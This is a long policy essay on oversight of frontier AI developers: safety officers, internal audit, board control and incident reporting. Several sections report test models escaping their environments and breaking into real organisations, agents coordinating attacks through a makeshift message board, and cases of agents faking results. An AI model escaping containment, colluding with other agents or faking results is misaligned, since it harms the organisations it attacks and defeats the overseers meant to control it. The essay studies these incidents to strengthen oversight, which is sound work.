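Requiring each company to name a responsible officer would improve on SB 53. British supervisors found it useful to know which manager was responsible for a problem, well before they considered punishing anyone. A state official who hears of an escaped model could call the named officer the same afternoon. Legislators could add the requirement to each state law in one sentence, and it would cost the companies almost nothing.

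### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic already has an accountable safety officer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the role in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. Staff can anonymously report breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to the officer, who also approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models and checks that the policy has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether safeguards are adequate. Their decisions go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

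This gives the officer authority over operations, which few compliance officers in finance have. The officer's independence is harder to establish. The policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed creates the post but does not require the board to decide the officer's appointment, pay or dismissal, or guarantee the officer a private meeting with the directors. Jared Kaplan, who held the post in December 2025, was also the company's chief science officer, so he was judging the safety of research he helped to lead. The EU Code's model would give those jobs to different executives.

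Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. British nuclear regulators would consider that a serious flaw, since they do not regard someone who helped develop a decision as independent of it. However, a founder who works closely with researchers may understand a warning faster than a professional risk officer would, and a chief executive may find a founder harder to dismiss. These advantages depend on Kaplan himself, so the next officer may not have them.

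The officer's power also depends on the policy, because an officer can hold colleagues only to the commitments it contains. Anthropic later issued a third version, which dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell short. The company explained the change at length in public, which is more than some of its competitors have done.

OpenAI divides safety oversight between a group of staff and a committee of directors. The staff group, called the Safety Advisory Group, reviews evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, and recommends what to do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership also makes the final decision, can accept any remaining risk and can decide without the group. Members who displease the chief executive could therefore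 lose their seats within a year, and the framework does not guarantee them a private hearing with the directors. Job security became a more practical concern in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons the researchers dispute.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is much more independent. It can demand reports from the company's leaders and review or reverse their decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and not an OpenAI executive. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that preserved the committee's power to halt a release, and few other safety bodies inside AI companies have that kind of outside backing.

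The committee has the powers the advisory group lacks, but its members are part-time directors who learn most of what they know from executives. The framework gives them "visibility into processes", but they have no full-time officer. OpenAI could have most of what the best financial rules require, without a new law, if the committee appointed the head of the advisory group and met alone with that person every month.

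### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework named three councils that might review a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues record that version 3, issued in September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The councils were not independent of management (the chief operating officer co-chaired one of them, the Responsibility and Safety Council), but naming them at least allowed outsiders to ask whether they had met.

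xAI made similar changes in August 2025. Its February draft committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, and the later version says that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found no formal reporting of risks to senior management or the board in xAI's framework, and no executive risk officer.

Meta's framework refers to a leadership team that makes decisions about risky models, but not to a risk officer. In its privacy programme, however, Meta has had officers with much stronger job protection since 2020. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required the company to pay $5 billion for privacy violations and reorganise its privacy oversight. An independent board committee must approve the compliance officers who run the programme, and only that committee can remove them. The officers and Mark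 Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must separately certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies with the settlement order, and they can personally face civil or criminal penalties for false certification. An outside assessor also reports to the committee every quarter.

The accord's signatories have promised nothing for AI safety as strong as Meta's privacy arrangement. That arrangement did not solve Meta's privacy problems, and in 2023 the FTC accused the company of failing to comply fully with the order. The agency relied partly on weaknesses that the outside assessor had found, so those findings did reach the regulator. The arrangement is also a counterexample to any claim that such officers are impractical at a fast-moving technology company with a powerful founder.

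| Role | Who appoints? | Who sets pay? | Who can dismiss? | Private access to the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team under the accord | No rule | No rule | No rule | Reports to a board committee, with no right to meet alone |
| Monitoring executive under the EU Code | The company | No rule | No rule | No guarantee |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule | Shares decisions with the board, with no guaranteed private meeting |
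| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | No published rule | Leadership decides whether to renew each term | No guarantee |
| Meta's privacy compliance officers | The company, with a board committee's approval | No rule in the order's main terms | Only the board committee | The committee oversees them and hears from an outside assessor |

In the invented AI company, the evaluator's options would depend on which of these designs the company had copied. Under Anthropic's, the evaluator could send the logs anonymously to an officer who has a say over the launch. Under OpenAI's, the directors could delay the launch, but somebody would first have to bring them the logs. Under Google DeepMind's or xAI's framework, the evaluator could not tell from the document who decides whether to launch.

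### How the frameworks score

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20%. Anthropic scored highest, at 49%, followed by G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. xAI scored 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

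The results on independent roles were worse. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven for internal audit. Only G42 had a well-defined management-level risk committee, made up of its chief responsible AI officer, two heads of risk-related departments and its general counsel. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver each scored 90% for oversight by a board committee, while nine companies scored 10% or less.

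A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that nobody yet knows how to measure many AI risks well, whereas companies have not adopted governance methods that other industries worked out long ago. This seems right, since a developer may need years of research to predict what a model will do, but its board could take over appointing a safety officer at its next meeting.

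Anthropic scored 90% on speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can raise concerns safely. Besides its anonymous channel, it promises to protect staff from retaliation and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. G42 also scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

These figures can mislead because they measure only what each company wrote in one document. xAI scored well because it promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers, yet the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, had ranked it last of five for the quality of its whistleblowing policies. OpenAI's low score predates the fuller policy it published in January 2026. A company may also have good practices that its framework omits. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, have internal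 auditors, for example, though their frameworks give those auditors almost no role in AI safety.

Later assessments give little reason to think that companies do much more than their documents describe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks "have weak teeth", and that the public commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to what those companies do. The Midas Project, which tracks changes to these policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies seem to set commitments aside when they conflict with a launch.

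In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods, and that its wording had been unclear. Even if OpenAI was sincere, its leadership was interpreting the company's own rule shortly before a launch. An officer outside the chief executive's control would have been better placed to interpret it.

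### The case for internal audit

Schuett first made the detailed case for internal audit at frontier developers in 2023, when none of them appeared to have an internal audit function for their AI risks. The proposal is attractive because it answers all four questions about independence without requiring a new kind of office. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, the board should approve the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, have a say in their pay, and meet them without senior managers present.

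Those standards bind a company only if it adopts them or a regulator requires it to. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia list their shares, does not. Schuett concludes that developers should not be left to adopt internal audit voluntarily and that regulation may eventually have to require it.

Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports and take them to the directors. Because these auditors work inside the company, an employee can show them secret technical material that would be dangerous to send outside it. This is an unusual job for auditors, but it would give an anonymous channel the independent recipient that SB 53 does not require.

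Gomez and colleagues describe what the auditors would examine. An audit of a model tests whether it has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards hold. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs rare expertise and goes out of date quickly. Auditors can also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but a company can pass them with written policies it doesn't follow. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit agency that had documented security policies but failed to fix the known flaw that hackers used in 2017.

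An audit of the surrounding systems would help most with the evaluator's problem. Before the tests began, auditors could have checked whether the closed environment was really closed and whether an unexplained connection would trigger an alarm.

After an escape, auditors are too slow to finish a review before the launch in three weeks. Even the "rapid" reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks. Auditors usually review high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major models. They recommend more frequent checks where risks change quickly, and automatic monitoring of some controls. Each extra audit takes time from the safety staff whom the auditors question, so adding audits does not always improve safety.

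Secrecy also makes auditing harder. Auditors need to see logs and test results to judge whether a control works, but the same material could help a thief or a hostile state. If the company shows them only its written procedures, they can judge only whether those procedures are sensible. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company, who can see the most sensitive material and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs to make the findings more credible. Auditors who cannot get the evidence should tell the board how little confidence to place in their conclusion.

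Schuett acknowledges other drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release, and fixing flaws that auditors found in the tests might have added weeks or months. Executives would resent the delay, especially if a competitor launched first. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so a company must train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing. A weak auditor would give directors false confidence, even with an excellent reporting line.

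Internal audit is still worth having despite these limits, but they are reasons not to rely on it for emergencies, which need someone with the facts and the authority to stop a test that day. Auditors can tell the board in advance whether such a person exists.

The table below compares five developers. The percentages are from Stelling and colleagues and describe published frameworks, not actual practice. All five companies, or their owners, have promised under the accord to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

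| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Responsible Scaling Officer (75%) | None in framework (0%) | None in framework (0%) | None in framework (0%) | None in framework (0%) |
| Board committee for AI risk | No dedicated committee, but the board receives reports (25%) | Safety and Security Committee (90%) | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
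| Internal audit of AI risk | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Speak-up culture | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 75% |
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Signed the EU Code in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Google | No | Safety and security chapter only |

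## Would a safety officer in an AI company hear of the danger and be free to report it?

No American law yet requires an AI developer to have an officer with both the job security of a fund's compliance officer and the reporting duty of a British bank's nominated officer. The argument for creating one rests on five premises:

1. Somebody notices the danger, and the news reaches the officer.
2. The officer can tell that they must report it.
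3. The officer can report it without losing the post.
4. The board acts on the report.
5. The regulator acts on the report.

A board and a regulator can partly substitute for each other, since one may act when the other won't, but nothing can substitute for an officer who never hears of the danger, misjudges it or is afraid to report it. If the officer has a four-in-five chance each of hearing of the danger, judging it correctly and daring to report it, a report goes out only about half the time. That could still be much better than current practice, of which the events of 2026 give some idea.

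### Who noticed the break-ins

During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that a model under test had broken into a real organisation's computer systems.

One team at OpenAI spotted the models' makeshift message board in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders who investigated the alert of 27 June also found it but advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the message board, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The models were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

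A new alert came on 19 July. By the next day OpenAI had linked its models to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight weeks after the first sighting. Nearly all of that delay came before the responsible leaders understood what their staff had seen.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found the incidents only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its old tests. It began the review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and by Friday had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

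| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main break-ins | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| Staff first noticed something wrong | Late May | 23 July |
| Company identified the break-ins | 20 July | 24 July |
| Company told the organisations affected | 20 July | 27 July, with one still out of reach on 30 July |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| Directors first heard | Not public | Not public |

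Much less is public about Meta's case. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that its model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta said that Irregular, an independent testing company, had accidentally given the model internet access. Anthropic's three incidents also involved Irregular's test environment. According to The News International, the website The Information had reported the break-in earlier on the day Meta disclosed it, so Meta may have been responding to a leak. The public does not know who noticed the break-in, when they noticed it, or how long Meta's leaders had known. Anthropic had alerted Irregular nine days before Meta's disclosure, and one discovery may have led to the other, but that is a guess.

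OpenAI says that once it understood the scale of the problem, its teams reported regularly to executives. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the date when its chief executive or board first heard. That date matters more than any technical detail for judging whether a safety officer would help. A state could obtain it by adding one line to the form companies use to report incidents.

### An officer cannot report what nobody has seen

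The Anthropic incidents are the best evidence against the first premise. Even an officer with complete job security and direct access to every director would have had nothing to tell them in May. Both companies have since said that they monitored their internal tests less closely than the products they sell. On this view, an officer is a distraction and the money should go to detection instead.

That is right about the unseen break-ins, but people at OpenAI already knew the facts and had not talked to each other. Under a firm rule that every unexplained escape be reported to one officer, that officer would have heard about both the sighting in May and the alert in June, with no better monitoring than OpenAI had at the time. In the invented company, the evaluator has told the team lead, and the officer will hear only if one of them is required to pass it on, as a British bank clerk is.

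Anthropic's review also took only two days once somebody ordered it. An officer with the authority to order it could have done so in the spring, without waiting for a competitor's disaster. Perhaps nobody would have thought of it. But internal auditors and nuclear inspectors look for unreported problems all year as part of their job, and a research team with a launch date is poorly suited to that work.

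The officer could also hear about a dangerous test before it starts. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could really do, and somebody has to approve such a change. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during evaluations. If each such test needed the officer's signature, the officer would know where the risky work was and could ask whether anyone had checked that the environment was closed. Contractors would have to be covered too, because Irregular's staff were closer to two of the three companies' incidents than most of the developers' own employees were.

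None of this guarantees good judgement. The responders in June knew about the message board and let the test run, and an officer might have agreed with them. But the officer would at least have known about the sighting in May and could have compared it with what happened in June.

The volume of reports looks manageable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results. The true number is surely higher, but it would have to be vastly higher to approach the number of money-laundering reports in Britain. METR wants companies to track these cases systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

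OpenAI has begun to repair its process for reporting concerns. It promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its return. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that kept Davis-Besse running. However, the published plan assigns the work to teams and does not make any one person responsible for combining what they know.

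A safety officer would probably hear of a danger that somebody in the company has already seen, provided that staff must report it to the officer. To hear of dangers that nobody has seen, the officer would also need the power to order people to look for them.

### Models that outsiders never use

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A release brings scrutiny, because customers complain, independent testers publish scores, and the developer normally issues a document describing the model's abilities and safeguards. A model kept inside the company has no customers, and the first outsiders to encounter this one were the organisations it attacked.

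Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that developers also use internal models to write code, evaluate other models and produce training data. A flawed model could affect its successors long before anyone outside the company had heard of it.

Current rules give regulators only partial information about how AI companies use their models internally. Under SB 53, companies send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the official page for these reports. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company describes how it uses a model. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither the law nor the code specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose. The EU's incident rules may not cover OpenAI's internal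 prototype, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Charnock and colleagues would have developers answer more pointed questions about how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training system a human expert reviews, who has access, and how employees report an incident. They accept that the answers could help competitors, or even help a misaligned model evade its safeguards, so they would publish only summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They also concede that the details might alarm a regulator, though this is hardly a drawback.

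Outside investigators can see more, but usually only afterwards and by invitation. OpenAI gave three researchers a total of six days on its premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They state that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI was unusually open, but the investigation came more than a month too late to help Hugging Face.

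A regulator can learn of a problem with a publicly sold model in several ways, including through the safety officer, but the officer may be the only way it learns of a problem with an internal model. Internal models are therefore the strongest reason to have such an officer and to make sure that nobody can silence them.

### Gauges and thresholds

AI developers have not agreed on limits like those used in a reactor's control room. The closest equivalent is a threshold in a company's safety framework, which usually describes an ability that would make a model dangerous.

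| | Limit at a British nuclear plant | Threshold in an AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The licensee, from a documented safety case | The company |
| Who can change it? | The licensee cannot change an approved rule alone | The company |
| How do staff know they have crossed it? | Usually from a measurement | From test results that somebody has to interpret |
| What must follow? | The licensee must act, and the regulator can order a shutdown | Whatever the company has promised |

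SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and follow them, but the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained. A company can therefore revise a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

These thresholds do have some effect on what companies do. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the level its framework calls critical, because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security.

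A safety officer would have trouble when the wording of a company's framework is unclear, as OpenAI's was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. An officer who disagreed with OpenAI's reading of its framework would have had no public ruling to cite. A British nuclear operator in a similar dispute could at least ask the regulator that had approved the rule.

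### Report the event, not the diagnosis

Even with hindsight, experts disagreed about whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state office that receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". LawAI considered the laws of California, New York and Illinois and thought the answer was far from clear. An officer with a day to decide and incomplete facts has little chance of knowing whether the law requires a report if lawyers are still unsure after weeks of public evidence.

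The companies also described similar events differently. OpenAI called its incident a warning shot. Anthropic at first considered its own closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both. Google had three cases, and Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a report that Google knew about them in July but disclosed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google reasoned that its model had done no harm and had stopped once it identified the companies it was dealing with as real.

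Google's explanation isn't absurd, but it shows why the second premise is the weakest of the three under current law. The news had reached a person or group at Google who could decide what to do with it, and they decided that the public didn't need to know. A safety officer applying the same standard would probably have agreed.

The officer's task becomes much easier if the law requires companies to report specific events and leaves the assessment of their significance for later. An engineer can check in an afternoon whether a model under test entered a computer system outside the test without permission. Every incident described here, including Google's, would meet that criterion, and nobody would have to estimate whether the flaw might one day kill more than 50 people. OpenAI has started a list of such events for internal use. Its planned triggers for escalation include attempts to get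 around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and defeating another organisation's security. A legislature could adopt that list and forbid companies to shorten it without the regulator's agreement.

Such a rule seems unlikely to produce the flood of useless reports that British banks send, since Anthropic's three incidents involved six test runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A broader trigger, such as any fault in a test environment, would produce far more reports and would tempt staff to treat reporting as a chore. Japan's unrealistic rule on reactor cracks is a warning against that.

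More seriously, a list covers only the kinds of trouble somebody has already imagined. A model that misled its testers might never set off any of these triggers. The officer still needs judgement and permission to report suspicions about such dangers, and it would be unfair to punish them for guessing wrong.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, whose staff OpenAI had invited in. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

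OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures. On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it has not published the details.

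The researchers answered in a letter to the board's safety committee and two advisory bodies, which they made public on 8 October. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each has a separate explanation:

- Korbak tried to follow the company's policies on dealing with METR, which OpenAI was still writing while the investigation went on. He has said elsewhere that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
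- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow their reasoning. He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before he shared anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and it didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

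All three deny leaking to The Information, which published an article about Astra in September, and say the article damaged their own work. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at the company ever raised with them. Balesni wrote on social media that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Much of the letter concerns the people who stayed at OpenAI. The three say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and they ask the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also want it to keep its models monitorable. OpenAI's own researchers had warned that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to Fortune (2026). Finally, they ask the company to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators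 lasting access similar to an employee's.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, and the answer may differ for each of the three. The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether the three broke them, and whether their safety work had anything to do with the decision. Dated copies of OpenAI's policies could settle whether the rules were clear. Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be accurate as far as they go, since a company may object to how an employee shared information without minding that it was about safety. That distinction won't reassure an employee who hears only that a colleague lost their job after talking to METR.

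### What the law would have protected

The three were not statutory officers. No law created their posts, required them to report to a regulator or took away management's power to dismiss them. Their case therefore shows how exposed safety staff are without an accountable officer, but it can't show that such an officer would fail.

California's whistleblower rules would probably not have helped much either. SB 53 protects reports to certain recipients, but a private evaluator such as METR is not one of them, even when the company has invited it in to look for dangers. Any of the three could have a claim if they also warned a manager about a qualifying danger or violation and OpenAI dismissed them partly for that, but nothing public establishes that this happened.

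The gap will matter more if OpenAI keeps Altman's promise, because many more employees will then deal with outside evaluators every day. Legislators could close much of it by protecting employees who report a danger to an evaluator that their company has engaged. Trade secrets are less of a concern than usual here, since the company can bind the evaluator to confidentiality before giving it access. Employees would still need to know which documents they may hand over, and the company should write that down before the next investigation begins.

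### The Anthropic researcher who resigned

Jacob Coxon, the other well-known insider of that autumn, had a different experience. He left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, where he worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He posted a resignation letter warning about the race to build ever more powerful AI. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the letter drew more than 100 million views within days, and BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that members of Congress responded with calls for new rules.

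Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council was considering a package of AI safeguards and that Menin urged whistleblowers to come forward. CBS News later reported that the "Anthropic whistleblower" repeated the warning in testimony.

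Coxon resigned and warned in public that AI could escape human control. Calling him a "whistleblower" can mislead, because it is not established that he revealed a hidden incident, that he had first used Anthropic's internal channel, or that the company punished him. His case is weak evidence of whether an officer could report a particular danger and keep the job, because he had already resigned.

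A researcher who works on pre-training may not count as a covered employee under SB 53, and so may have no right to use its anonymous channel. A safety officer who heard only from covered employees would not hear from people like Coxon, who see how the most capable models are made. Everyone in the company should be able to raise concerns with the officer.

### Dismissed for the manner, not the message

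A company that wants to dismiss someone for raising a safety concern can usually find another reason. Safety staff handle its most sensitive information, talk to outsiders and often annoy their colleagues. A long enough search of their email will probably turn up a broken rule. It may be a good rule, and the employee may really have broken it. HBOS cited a reorganisation when it dismissed Paul Moore, and OpenAI has cited confidentiality. On this argument, a law against retaliation changes the reason a company gives for a dismissal but doesn't prevent the dismissal.

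Two changes would fix most of this, and both are easier to make for one officer than for a whole safety department. The first is to let independent directors decide whether to dismiss the officer, as they do for a fund's compliance officer. They may well side with the chief executive, but they would see the evidence, hear the officer and have to accept a written reason. Korbak says he was given his reason orally, on the day a security guard walked him out of the building.

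The other is to make the report itself a legal duty, with a named recipient. Korbak and OpenAI disagree about whether he dealt with METR properly. There would be much less room for such a disagreement if the law required an officer to send specified facts to a specified state office within a day. The company could still dismiss an officer who gave the same facts to a newspaper, and it should be able to, because safety officers don't need protection from every confidentiality rule.

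These protections would cover the officer but not the people who supply the officer's information. Most of them would still work for managers who can dismiss them, and if they keep quiet, the officer won't learn of the danger. A company could reduce that risk by requiring the officer's agreement, or a vote of the independent directors, before it dismisses anyone who has brought the officer a serious concern in the past year. This would sometimes delay a justified dismissal by a few weeks, a minor drawback for a department that may have a few dozen people.

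## Would boards and regulators act on the report?

Once the officer has sent the report, what happens next depends on people the officer doesn't control. Directors can stop a test or delay a launch, but at most leading AI developers the founders can replace some or all of the directors. Regulators don't owe their jobs to the company, but few of them can stop a model.

### Who can remove the directors

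| Company | Who elects and removes directors | Who chairs the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit whose directors choose their own successors | An outside director |
| Anthropic, once it lists its shares | A trust for most seats, and the seven founders for the rest | Daniela Amodei, the company's president |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Zuckerberg |
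| Alphabet (Google) | Shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin together holding 52.7% of the votes | An outside director |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Shareholders, with Elon Musk holding most of the votes | Musk |

At SpaceX, reporting to the board is close to reporting to Musk. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of a special class of shares elect a majority of the directors, and Musk controls that class. Fortune (2026) reports that only those shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so he can't be removed without his consent. National Law Review describes a block of 85.1% of the votes with no end date.

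Zuckerberg has more than 61% of Meta's votes and about 14% of the economic interest, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. But Meta's privacy settlement limits his power over the directors on its privacy committee. An independent committee nominates them, and only a supermajority of the board can dismiss them, the FTC explained in 2019.

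Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that this committee, now called audit and privacy, also oversees legal compliance for Meta's generative AI products. A safety officer at Meta should therefore want to report to it rather than to the obvious alternative, the risk and strategy committee. That committee weighs growth against risk, lacks the settlement's protections and met twice in the second half of 2025.

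Page and Brin can outvote all of Alphabet's other shareholders if they vote together. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a risk committee of three independent directors, which the board created in October 2025. The committee can question any employee, meet senior managers in private and recommend whom to appoint as a risk executive. It met once before the end of that year. The same three directors make up the audit committee, which met 13 times, so they may have enough power but too little time to use it.

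Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders will jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders stay in the arrangement for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

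On paper, this gives a safety officer a majority of directors whom the chief executive cannot remove, but that majority has been fragile. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's charter, reports that one of their four seats was empty by October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter lets the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the six had split evenly over delaying a launch.

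The trustees could not have stepped in quickly either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so their main power is to change the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and someone who taught physics at Harvard. They could understand a safety officer's report, but they would need somebody to explain the logs.

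A law that gives the officer access to "the board" is therefore too vague. At Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, the chair is an executive. The law should give the officer access to independent directors, and where possible to those the founders find hardest to remove. The board committee in the White House accord would have the same weakness if its members owed their seats to the chief executive.

Founder control can help safety. Zuckerberg could postpone a model for a year and no shareholder could overrule him, whereas the chief executive of an ordinary company might lose the job for doing so. But when a founder has that much control, the safety officer has to persuade one person, the founder, and reporting to the board adds little.

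### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had more legal independence than almost any others in the industry. They sat on the board of a non-profit that controlled the business, no investor could vote them out, and most held no shares. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Many of the staff also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Altman returned on terms that replaced most of the directors who had voted against him. Microsoft and the employees had no vote on the board, but they had leverage because the staff could move to Microsoft and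 take the company's value with them.

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director himself, testified in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. He had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, and he kept the memo from him because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The memo therefore reached directors who were willing to act on it and did so.

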